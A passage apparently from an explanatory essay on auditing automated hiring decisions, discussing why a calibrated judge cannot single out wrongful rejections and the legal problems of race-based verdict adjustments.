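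Case 3, where about 11% of group B's unflagged rejections are wrong, is harder. If nothing in the judge's output or in the numbers describing the application separates the wrong rejections from the correct ones, a perfectly calibrated judge would give each one about an 11% probability of being wrong. The employer could then flag all or none of them, but couldn't pick out the wrong ones.

Adjusting verdicts also raises a legal question that correcting a monthly statistic does not. If the adjustment uses an applicant's race, two applications that differ only in race can get different flags, which is close to what critics of group-rate tests object to. Leaving race out only partly avoids this, because other information in the application correlates with race.
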